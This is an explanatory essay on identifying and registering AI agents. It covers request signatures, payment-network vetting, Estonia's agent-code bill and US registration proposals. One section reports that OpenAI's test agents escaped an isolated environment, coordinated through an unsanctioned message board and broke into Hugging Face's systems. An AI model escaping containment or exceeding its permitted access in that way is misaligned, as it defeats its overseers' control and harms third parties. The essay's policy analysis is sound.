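A thief who steals a provider's private key can sign requests as that provider. The draft has no procedure for revoking a key. The provider can remove the key from its published list, but each website keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the list. In the draft's sample list, a copy lasts for a day, so some websites could accept a stolen key for up to a day after the provider removes it.

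A thief may not need the key, because the signature only has to cover the website's name and the address of the keys, not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who captured a signature with only this minimum coverage could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. Signing more of the request reduces this risk, and the encryption that websites normally use makes signatures hard to capture. Anyone who stole the woman's own key could sign new delegations in her name.

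Most web requests are unsigned, and either a person or a program could have sent them, so a missing signature gives a website almost no information about the sender. Meunier and Major let each website decide how to handle unsigned requests.

### What is in use in 2026

Automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to a Cloudflare figure reported by PPC Land. This share includes requests from search engines and other crawlers as well as agents.

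*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of how agents identify themselves and covers 30 widely used products available at the end of 2025.

| What the researchers found in public documentation | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A stable program name and IP addresses that websites can check | 7 |
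| A program name like that of the Chrome browser, sent from home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Browsers and agents send a program name with every request, but anyone can change that name, so it proves little without a signature or a known IP address. Staufer and colleagues read documents and corresponded with companies but did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves without documenting it. The companies have also had almost a year to change their practices. The share of agents' requests that carry a signature would measure adoption better than the number of products does, but there seems to be no public figure for it.

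Akamai, which like Cloudflare handles traffic for other companies' websites, already verifies agents' signatures before their requests reach a site. The site's owner chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block each agent. A related IETF draft describes a "card" on which the company behind an agent could state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect.

Payment networks go further by vetting agents. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, an agent must pass Visa's reliability checks before it gets its own signing key. The agent's signed message indicates whether the agent is requesting product details or making a purchase. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* adds that the message indicates whether the customer has an account or has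 dealt with the shop before, and can carry payment information. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop checks the signature using the same underlying standard as Web Bot Auth.

This is the closest thing agents have to a licence, though a private company issues it and the vetting covers the agent, not the person using it. The card links the agent to a person, since a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard also wants to rely on the card, by having shopping agents pay with a "tokenized" version of the customer's chosen card, meaning a substitute for the real card number. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) describes a new version of Visa's wallet for agents, which the head of Visa's cryptocurrency laboratory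 announced on 22 November.

Few people shop through AI agents yet. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that within months, but its chief executive called the business "very small" compared with the rest of the company. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, which implies that the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. These figures cover all purchases through agents, whether or not the agents identified themselves.

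### Who should issue the identifier?

A central issuer can withdraw an identifier and answer questions about it. In the main design that South and colleagues propose, the issuer is the login company, and websites already have well-tested software for working with such companies. But the login company may see which websites check the woman's agent.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a user would keep and show directly to a website, revealing only the facts the website needs. No single company would have to see every check, but renewing and withdrawing credentials on a large scale would take more work. The researchers expect a mixture of the two systems to be most practical.

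Hadfield and colleagues propose that a third-party registry issue the pseudonymous identifiers. The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, listing the models it uses, the tests it has undergone, the person or company behind it, what it is allowed to do and who approved that. A neutral party could keep the sensitive entries and disclose them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start such a system without new legislation, using existing and proposed standards.

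They call the identifiers "pairwise", which in OpenID Connect means each website sees a different code for the same user. If they intend the same for agents, two airlines could not tell by comparing codes that they were dealing with the same agent. This would protect the woman's privacy, but neither airline would learn that her agent had caused trouble at the other unless both complained to the registry.

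Estonia's register of agent codes is another central scheme. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that agents need decentralised identifiers instead, because a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. Anyone can create a decentralised identifier from a public key without asking an authority, and prove ownership by signing with the private key. A shared database, generally a blockchain, stores the identifiers.

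This seems overstated, because a provider that starts a million instances can number them as it does so. Blocking a decentralised identifier also achieves little. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so a blocked agent could return under a new one almost at once. They propose tying each agent to a human through a delegation, with the human using an existing login or their own decentralised identifier. But if the human's decentralised identifier costs just as little to replace, the website is no better off. To trace an agent to a legal person, it still needs a bank, login company or government to vouch for somebody.

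Decentralised identifiers have a clearer advantage for people who run agents themselves, because these people have no provider to issue them an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest a different solution, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issue of security certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, but doesn't check who the applicant is. An equivalent for agents would keep honest home operators from being shut out, but it would not help anyone trace an operator.

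### Would websites refuse agents without one?

Radio amateurs give their call signs partly because other amateurs expect it. Chan and colleagues think websites could put similar pressure on agents by turning away those without identifiers or limiting how many requests they can make. Their precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. No central authority enforced it, but browsers warned people about websites that did not use it, and it gradually became the norm.

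Many websites already challenge or refuse automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tried to open the home pages of 555 sites with two declared automated clients, and 119 of the sites (21%) challenged or refused at least one of them. Of those sites, 91 used an identifiable commercial bot-management service, and 61 used the same one. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found a recognisable anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages in its data, and about three quarters of these used Cloudflare's. If one or two bot-management companies favoured signed requests by default, a large part of the web would presumably follow without site owners doing anything. HTTPS spread in much the same way through a few popular browsers.

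A browser can always tell when a website has no certificate, but a website that receives an unsigned request cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent it. If the website refused every unsigned request, it would lose nearly all its human visitors, so it can refuse only the agents it recognises.

Agents can avoid recognition fairly easily. Besides the six products in the Agent Index that resemble an ordinary Chrome user, Staufer and colleagues mention Browser Use, whose makers advertise that it browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant and need not obey restrictions meant for crawlers. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that website operators can no longer distinguish people from legitimate agents and scrapers.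 Researchers are trying to restore that ability. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for instance, presents a framework for recognising web agents by their technical fingerprints, but agent makers can presumably change those fingerprints too.

An agent can be worse off for identifying itself honestly. Twelve of the 555 sites in the census had published an llms.txt file, which helps AI systems read a website, yet neither of the declared clients could read those sites' home pages. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that declaring oneself an agent will remain a disadvantage until agents can prove what they are. Signatures would provide some of that proof, but an agent's maker benefits from adopting them only if websites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones.

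Shops have little reason yet to offer better treatment to agents that identify themselves. If agents make 0.4% of online purchases, a typical shop would lose at most one sale in 250 by turning them all away, and would gain no more than that by setting up signature checks. The incentive should grow as more people shop through agents, but so will the sales lost by refusing unidentified agents acting for paying customers.

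Websites could instead test every visitor and require an identifier from those who fail. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs (puzzles and behavioural checks meant to distinguish people from programs), but acknowledge that software is getting better at passing them. Harder tests would inconvenience human visitors, and Hadfield and colleagues list the trouble of proving that one is not an AI among the drawbacks of any identity system.

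Refusing agents without identifiers is more promising where an agent can't get by just by looking like an ordinary browser, such as when it needs a payment network or a telephone line. Chan and colleagues would start with large financial transactions and services that contact people, and would still give agents without IDs some access. That approach would not have helped the airline, because the woman's agent reserved and dropped seats without paying, and if she had run the agent herself, she could have removed its identifier. The airline might instead ask for a small deposit before holding a seat, which would deter both people and agents from abusing reservations.

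## Estonia's register of agent codes

A website can trace an agent to a legal person only if somebody vouches for that person's identity, as Estonia's government already does for its residents. In June 2026 the government decided to extend its identity system to AI agents, and much of the foreign press reported that Estonia was giving bots official identities, or even rights. The plan has shrunk considerably since then. On 12 November the cabinet approved a bill that would let a person register a code for an agent acting on their behalf. Parliament must approve the bill before anyone can register.

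### Personal codes and mandates

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. The government's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, compares it to an address. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file a person's records under it. It isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger who learns it can do nothing with it.

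To log in or sign a document, a person needs an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Each relies on cryptographic keys and a PIN. Estonia's 1.3 million people log in this way nearly 500 million times a year, or more than once per person per day, and give more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures a year.

Estonians also act for one another online under mandates, which are permissions that software can read. An accountant can file a company's tax return under her own login, with only the rights the company has given her. A parent can see a child's prescriptions. Ilves counts at least 191 permissions he can give other people for tax and customs reporting alone.

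Each mandate records who grants it, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Two invented entries show where an agent would fit.

| Who grants it | Who receives it | What it allows | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery (company code) | Its accountant (personal code) | File the bakery's tax returns | The bakery withdraws it |
| A carpenter (personal code) | His agent (agent code) | See his income records and draft his tax return | 30 April |

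The second entry is impossible today because the agent has no code to put in the second column. If the carpenter wants an agent to draft his return on the tax board's website, he has to let it log in as him. The agent can then access everything he can, and the tax board cannot tell that software did the work.

### What the June headlines got wrong

The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an announcement dated 17 June, describes the original plan. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations. An owner would be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, for example, or cap the size of the payments it could draw up.

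Bloomberg's headline, which Ilves quotes, was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers." Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) treated the codes as if they already existed, but the board had only agreed to develop them. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) and Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* reported that each agent would get its own number.

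The plan did not give agents any rights. Even with a code, the carpenter's agent could not own property, make contracts or be sued in its own name, as a legal person can. It could use only powers of his own that he had delegated to it, and he could take them back. Ilves writes that Estonia is "not (now)" aiming to grant agents new rights or legal personhood, which leaves open the possibility that a later government will decide differently.

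The headlines about identity were more understandable, because the government had itself used the word. Its announcement referred to "official digital identities for AI agents", and Michal called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*.

Officials now describe the plan differently. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, said in October that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents identities of their own. Ilves, writing personally and not for the government, had explained the idea in much the same way in August. In the design he described, the code belongs to the person, who can entrust it to whatever software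 they are using at the time.

### From many agents to one

| Version of the plan | Who could have a code | How many agents |
|---|---|---|
| June announcement | people, companies and organisations | no limit stated |
| Design that Ilves described in August | people, and perhaps companies | one code per person, usable by one or many agents |
| Initial plan for the bill | individuals and companies | several per person |
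| Draft by late October | individuals only | one per person |

The August design avoids some of the problems of registering every agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another Estonian technologist, who points out that one person could have dozens of agents in a single day, counting every version. Under the August design, they would all share one code. It would be kept in a separate register and start with a 9 so that nobody could mistake it for a personal code. Somebody running an open-weight model at home could use a code as easily as a large provider's customer. This is an advantage over identifiers that only providers issue, and it answers part of the open-source objection.

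The meaning of the October limit is less clear. Daily Baltic reports that each individual will be able to register one agent. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes the bill the cabinet approved as letting people register a unique agent code. If each person gets one code for all their agents, they lose little, although an investigator would need other records to work out which agent had acted. If the code covers only one program, a person's other agents will presumably keep logging in as their owner.

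Leaving out companies may matter more. Businesses deal with the state all year round and already use mandates heavily, so they would probably have been among the first to want codes. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had promoted a registration framework for businesses only weeks earlier. The government intends to see how the system works for individuals before deciding on further steps. This is cautious, since a mistake by the carpenter's agent does less damage than one by an agent running a payroll, but it keeps the users who probably have the most to gain out of the trial.

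### What the bill would and wouldn't require

The bill amends the Public Information Act, which also regulates systems that the whole Estonian state shares. A draft from two years earlier, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja keeleseaduse muutmise seadus* (2024), would have amended the same Act to add a central system for managing mandates.

Registration appears to be voluntary, since Daily Baltic and Teige both describe the bill as letting people register. This makes one of the bill's main aims difficult to achieve. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов* (Pruul, 2026), a report in an Estonian business newspaper, the code is meant to show clearly whether a person or their agent performed an action. The tax board can infer from an agent code on a return that an agent was involved, but if there is no code, the carpenter may have written the return himself or let an unregistered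 agent log in as him. Websites have the same problem with unsigned requests.

The codes would go into a shared register where authorities could look up whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic does not mention access for private companies. If only authorities can query the register, an airline that receives a code would have to ask one of them to trace the owner, much as American police ask the FAA about a drone.

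Daily Baltic also doesn't mention any duty for a service that receives a code, such as accepting it, checking it or treating the agent differently. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is still working out how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what it may do. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project on this, running from May 2026 to April 2028. RIA intends to test the arrangements on one service process. The government's agent-code plan separately covers how an owner grants authority to an agent.

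RIA wants services to treat three kinds of permission separately. The carpenter might let his agent read his income records but not submit anything, or let it submit a return only after he signs it. A code only identifies the person behind the agent, so a mandate is still needed to show that he permitted a particular action. The delegation tokens described earlier combine identification and permission, but Estonia would keep codes and mandates in separate systems, and services would have to consult both.

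If parliament passes the bill soon, Estonians could hold agent codes for a year or more before most services can process them.

### Cybernetica's warning

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that Daily Baltic describes as an architect of Estonia's e-government. In 11 pages of comments to the government, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Cybernetica advised ministries not to approve the draft.

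Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, objected mainly that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent would also need strong authentication (a reliable way to prove its identity) and a means of signing, both about as secure as those people use. He warned that if the agent's security were weaker and users gave it broad authority, the scheme could lower overall security.

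Like a personal code, an agent code would prove nothing by itself, so the agent needs a secret key and the service needs a way to check that the agent has it.

The second part concerns where the agent keeps that key. A thief who wants to sign as the carpenter needs his ID card and his PIN. An agent that works overnight must be able to use its key without him, and on a home computer that key might be in an ordinary file. If he has authorized the agent to do everything he can do at the tax board and the bank, anyone who copies the file can do the same without his card or PIN. If the agent's mandate only lets it view his income and draft a return, the thief could invade his privacy but could not empty his account.

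Whether security would fall depends on how people use agents now. Stan describes agents that log in as their users, with access to everything. Even a fairly weak key with a narrow mandate would be safer for these users. But many Estonians presumably do not let an agent into their bank or tax account, and for them a weak official key would be a new risk. A state register might encourage them to take that risk, because they would reasonably assume that the state had checked that the system was safe.

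Ansper's objection persuades me that the government should settle how agents prove who they are, and limit the powers a mandate can give them, before it invites people to register. The objection doesn't rule out agent codes altogether, and Ansper's conditions describe what a safer version would need.

### The ministries and the minister's reply

No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Only the State Chancellery did, and its approval is little evidence of wider support because it serves the prime minister and published the June announcement. The ministries may have needed more time or wanted changes, and the reported facts do not show that they all shared Cybernetica's view. Still, the lack of approvals was a poor result for a project that the prime minister had personally endorsed. The cabinet approved the bill less than three weeks after Daily Baltic reported that result.

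Vahtras defended the plan by pointing out that people already use agents for tasks such as analysing emails, reviewing bank balances, and finding and buying cheaper flights. Giving an agent credit card details to buy a ticket creates a security risk, and the minister argued that such cases show why agents need state regulation.

The flight is an odd example for this bill. The seller is a private and often foreign company that may have no access to the register. The agent would also still hold the card details, and a code would not stop it from leaking them. The payment networks address that risk much more directly by giving the agent a substitute for the card number. The code makes more sense for dealings with Estonian public services, which already file everything under personal codes and use mandates.

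Vahtras also says that the code gives an agent no identity of its own. This addresses the fear that Estonia was creating artificial citizens, but not Ansper's objection, which applies whether the code identifies the agent or its owner.

The limit of one agent per individual reduces the harm that a faulty system could do at first, which partly answers the complaint that the government had not prepared the plan adequately, but it does not supply the missing authentication. According to Pruul, the approved bill aims to make agents' actions safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. A register can tie a code to a person, but safety and control depend on the keys and mandates, and as of 21 October RIA still listed the checking of agents' authority among the things its project had to define. The most important objection therefore seems to remain open. Supporters have called the plan a bold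 step and critics have called it a PR stunt. Which description is fairer will depend largely on whether working authentication arrives with the register.

### What the register could show about compliance

The register has not opened yet, so it has no track record. Because registration is voluntary, the register will not provide a compliance rate, though it could provide a count of people who have registered. If 13,000 people registered, that would be 1% of the population, but most of the other 99% might not use agents. The figure that matters is the share of people who have registered a code among those who let an agent act for them. Calculating it would also require the number of people who use agents this way, which the register would not provide.

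Public services could get a closer estimate by counting the tax returns or applications that arrive with an agent code. This count would miss agents that log in as their owners, the practice the scheme is supposed to replace. An anonymous survey asking people whether they had ever lent an agent their login would help, particularly if the government ran it before the register opened and again a year later.

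Estonia's "data tracker" gives some idea of how voluntary schemes fare there. The tracker, which has been on the state portal since 2017 (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026), lets people see who has looked up their data in state databases, when and why. *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that agencies could choose whether to join, and that they had connected only 22 of the more than 300 databases that a new duty to join would cover. On 26 November, two weeks after approving the agent code, the government approved a separate amendment to the same Act to make joining compulsory.

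The comparison with the tracker fits services better than individuals. An agency that joins the tracker does the work, while the public gets most of the benefit. A person who registers an agent code could benefit directly, by giving the agent less access than a full login would. But a service that accepts agent codes would be in the agencies' position, with software to build and few registered users at first. If services can decide for themselves whether to accept the codes, many may take as long as the agencies did, and people would have little reason to register a code that few services recognise.

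The tracker could also make registration less worrying for owners if it covered the register of agent codes, because they could see which authorities had looked them up. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, credits the tracker with helping to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The expanded version would include databases used by the police and the Internal Security Service, although people under surveillance would find out about the searches only after the proceedings had ended.

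## Proposals for registration in US law

American law has no equivalent of Estonia's agent code. So far, its AI registration duties fall on the companies that make the systems. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has opened registration for large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

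The European Union's AI Act applies to much smaller companies. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, will generally have to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems of this kind to December 2027. Public authorities that use such systems will also have to register, but the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose.

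Neither law would require the woman with the Lisbon agent to register. If her agent ran on a large developer's model, New York would have the developer's name on file, but that would not help an airline find her. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, there might be no entry relevant to her agent's conduct.

### Werbach's three tiers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register for agents modelled partly on company registration. Unlike a drone, a limited company does not exist until its founders register it. It can then own property and make contracts, and the founders normally risk only the money they put in. Werbach wants the registration of agents to be "constitutive" in the same way, creating a new kind of legal object to which the law can attach rules. The register would run on a blockchain.

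| Tier | What it requires or creates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | a unique identifier for the agent | making the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes | giving legal protections to those who register |
| Full | a surety bond and a Ricardian contract | making sure there is money, and a procedure, for settling disputes |

A Ricardian contract is an agreement that both people and software can read. A surety bond guarantees payment of valid claims up to a set amount. Under Werbach's plan, the registrant would post the bond through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can release money when certain conditions are met. Suppose the woman's agent had a $5,000 bond and an arbitrator awarded the airline $3,000 for the dropped reservations. The bond could cover the claim without anyone having to find her.

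The main reward for registering is limited liability, a cap on what the registrant can lose if the agent does harm. Courts could remove the cap from people who abuse it, just as they sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners liable. Werbach also expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price cover for agents. Affordable insurance would be another reason to register, and more registrations would give insurers better information, so the system could grow without a government mandate.

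Unlike the citizens band licence, this would give operators something that an unregistered person could not have. Fortune (2026) published an argument for a similar Delaware proposal to create an "artificial intelligence company", which would give people harmed by an autonomous system a defined target for their claims. Arbel and colleagues also propose the "A-corp", a company-like body through which agents would act using cryptographic keys. They compare its register to the state records that a bank checks before lending to a company, to confirm that the company exists and find out who can act for it.

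### What limited liability is worth to a hobbyist

Limited liability is valuable to someone who expects to be sued. Most hobbyists probably don't, and registering would make them easier to sue.

Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $20,000 of damage, and that the victim of an unregistered agent traces the operator one time in ten. The unregistered operator's expected loss is $2 a year. If registration makes tracing certain but caps liability at $1,000, the expected loss falls to $1, a saving of $1 a year before any fee. With a cap of $5,000, the expected loss rises to $5, and registering leaves the operator worse off. In general, when registration makes tracing certain, it reduces the operator's expected loss only if the cap divided by the damage is less than the chance of tracing an unregistered operator. The harder it is to trace unregistered agents, the lower the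 cap must be to give operators a reason to register.

A hobbyist who owns a house might still pay to avoid a small risk of financial ruin, but can already form an ordinary limited liability company in any state. Such a company's liability cap does not usually protect people from claims over their own negligence, so a hobbyist who configured an agent carelessly could still be liable. Because bad configuration is a hobbyist's most likely mistake, Werbach's protection would have to go further than ordinary company law to be much use.

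The people with the most to gain from registration are those whose agents sign contracts or trade with substantial sums, and those who have reason to think their agents are dangerous. Veil-piercing is meant to deal with the second group, but it applies only after the harm has occurred. Someone also has to bear any loss above the cap. Only the full tier requires a bond, so an airline harmed by a standard-tier agent might find that the agent is properly registered but no money is available to cover the loss. A regulator could raise the cap or require a bond from everyone, but either change would make registration less attractive to hobbyists.

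### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different reward, access to the largest online platforms. His *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, would let users appoint an agent to shop, post and change account settings for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to maintain an interface that such agents could use on the same terms as a person.

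The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC could allow providers to register by declaring their own compliance, known as self-attestation. The FTC or an independent certification body it recognises would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certification bodies would also assess agents periodically against published standards. A provider with a certificate would be presumed to comply, but the FTC could overturn this presumption with evidence.

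Agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove. An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow her directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit at her expense. It would also have to keep real-time records that she could inspect, and could pass her authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violations, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

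Warner's June announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), calls the proposed system a registry of trusted, secure AI agents. Under the draft, however, the provider registers. One entry could cover an agent with millions of users without listing any of them.

CyberScoop reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but no clause in the draft plainly requires this. The draft would direct the FTC to make rules ensuring that a request on a user's behalf is "verifiable", and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. A platform might satisfy these provisions by confirming that the account holder had authorised the agent, even if the account was in a false name.

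### Registering an agent you wrote yourself

The draft uses "custodial user agent" to mean an agent that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. Its definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone who wrote their own shopping agent would therefore have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large retailer's interface, a requirement that users of commercial agents would not face.

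| How the agent reaches the website | Who must register under the June draft |
|---|---|
| A commercial agent uses a large platform's interface | the company that provides the agent |
| An agent that she wrote uses the same interface | she must |
| Either agent operates her web browser as if it were her | the draft has no specific rule |
| Either agent visits a site below the 50 million threshold | nobody |

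Registering might be easy if the FTC accepted self-attestation. She would need only one registration however many agents she wrote, because registration covers the provider. But the draft does not make clear whether she could start before the FTC finished its evaluation, and 180 days is a long wait for a weekend project. Some of the duties also make little sense for her, such as keeping records available to herself and not exploiting her own data. A short form for people who serve no one else would remove most of this burden, and the FTC might be able to write one under its power to set uniform terms for self-attestation.

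She could also avoid the interface and let her agent operate her browser. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the draft bill does not address this arrangement and has agents enter through a separate "door". The bill lets a platform refuse an agent from an unregistered provider, but the platform has to recognise the agent first. Registration will attract home operators only if the official interface works noticeably better than letting an agent use a browser.

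Warner's office has since turned the draft into a bill, which Warner introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version assumes that consumers will get their agents from third-party providers. That assumption fits poorly with the June clause on people who run their own agents, and the committee should choose between them.

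Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the scheme also depends on conditions that do not exist yet, including private and secure dealings between agents and platforms. The draft gives NIST 180 days after enactment to identify or publish the technical standards, and the whole Act would take effect within a year.

### The Hugging Face breach

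On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They were parallel copies of advanced models it was testing and had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had carried out the attack.

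Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day of OpenAI's report and cited the breach to support a wider package of AI bills. Davis Wright Tremaine says the breach illustrates well why the bill requires security safeguards and auditable records and lets platforms withdraw access from malicious agents. However, the agents got in by exploiting vulnerabilities rather than asking for access through an approved interface, so a register of approved providers would not have kept them out.

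The breach is also poor evidence for registering private individuals, because the operator was one of the world's best-known AI companies. It does support keeping records that can be matched, since tracing the attack depended on connecting the two companies' evidence. With a list of large developers, Hugging Face would have known whom to contact, but not which developer was responsible.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

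*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, were introducing the Stop Rogue AI Act that day. The bill, which concerns agents inside organisations, would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying them securely. The standards would cover how to verify what agents do on an organisation's systems, test their security and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

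Organisations would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents. Gottheimer said this would help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work to have civilian federal agencies apply the standards. The bill would also push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet the standards, which would be voluntary for most other organisations.

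An inventory of this kind is a private register. A bank could use it to find out which employee had started an agent, but it would contain nothing about a stranger's agent that visits the bank's website. Hugging Face could not have found OpenAI's agents in its own inventory either. OpenAI's inventory and logs might have been more useful, provided the logs covered what its test agents did after escaping. OpenAI could then have compared the agents' times and actions with Hugging Face's evidence as soon as it learned of the attack.

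The security and internet companies Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox support the bill, as do the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. Sabin cautioned that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress and that American officials were urging the G20 countries to regulate AI lightly. Neither the Gottheimer and Lawler bill nor Warner's appears to have received a vote by early December. Unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

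### Can software and existing law do the job?

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, give the fullest argument that agents can become acceptably safe without a new regime of this sort in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They use agency law, which governs what happens when one person acts for another, to identify problems to avoid: agents that exceed their authority, agents that go rogue, and third parties who do not know what an agent may do. They then look for engineering solutions, arguing that AI agents are software and do not respond to penalties as human agents do.

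Desai and Riedl's first solution is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A common worry in the legal literature is an agent that orders a thousand pizzas. A pizza company can design its API to reject an order that large, whoever sent it. The airline could likewise limit how many unpaid seats any customer holds, without needing the woman's name. The second solution is value alignment, training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful outputs or take harmful actions. Desai and Riedl want this training to teach agents to be loyal to the user and avoid conflicts of interest, which Warner's draft would make legal duties. They also want agents to explain themselves, so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

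Existing law can deal with some agents. When Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to honour, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The tribunal did not need a register of chatbots, because everybody knew the chatbot was Air Canada's. For a similar reason, California could sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other alleged cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety.

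The replies focus on cases where the operator is unknown. Werbach argues that tort, contract and agency law all presuppose some way to identify the responsible party, which agents often remove. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own registration system, but this point does not depend on it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also begins with agency law but concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, partly because the usual methods of monitoring and punishing human agents may not work on software that acts so quickly and at such scale.

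An API can only limit agents that use it, not those that operate a browser like a person or, as at Hugging Face, break in. It also protects only the organisation that designed it, and a person receiving abusive emails from an agent has no API to tighten. Alignment would help here if the operator used a well-trained model and did not alter it, but even a well-trained model has to guess what a vague instruction means. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) acknowledges that this under-specification is a recognised problem in both computer science and law.

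Desai and Riedl make a good case against requiring registration for every agent that shops, because sellers can prevent most foreseeable accidents more cheaply by limiting what their own systems accept. The case is much weaker for agents that contact strangers or publish things about them, because those strangers have no technical means of limiting the agents and need to know whom to ask to stop.

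### Who gains from a licence

Another objection is that registration and vetting protect large companies from competition. The costs of audits, lawyers and record-keeping do not rise in proportion to the number of users. If certification cost a provider $100,000 a year, a company with ten million users would pay one cent per user, while a start-up with 1,000 users would pay $100 per user. Large companies might therefore welcome rules they find burdensome if their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

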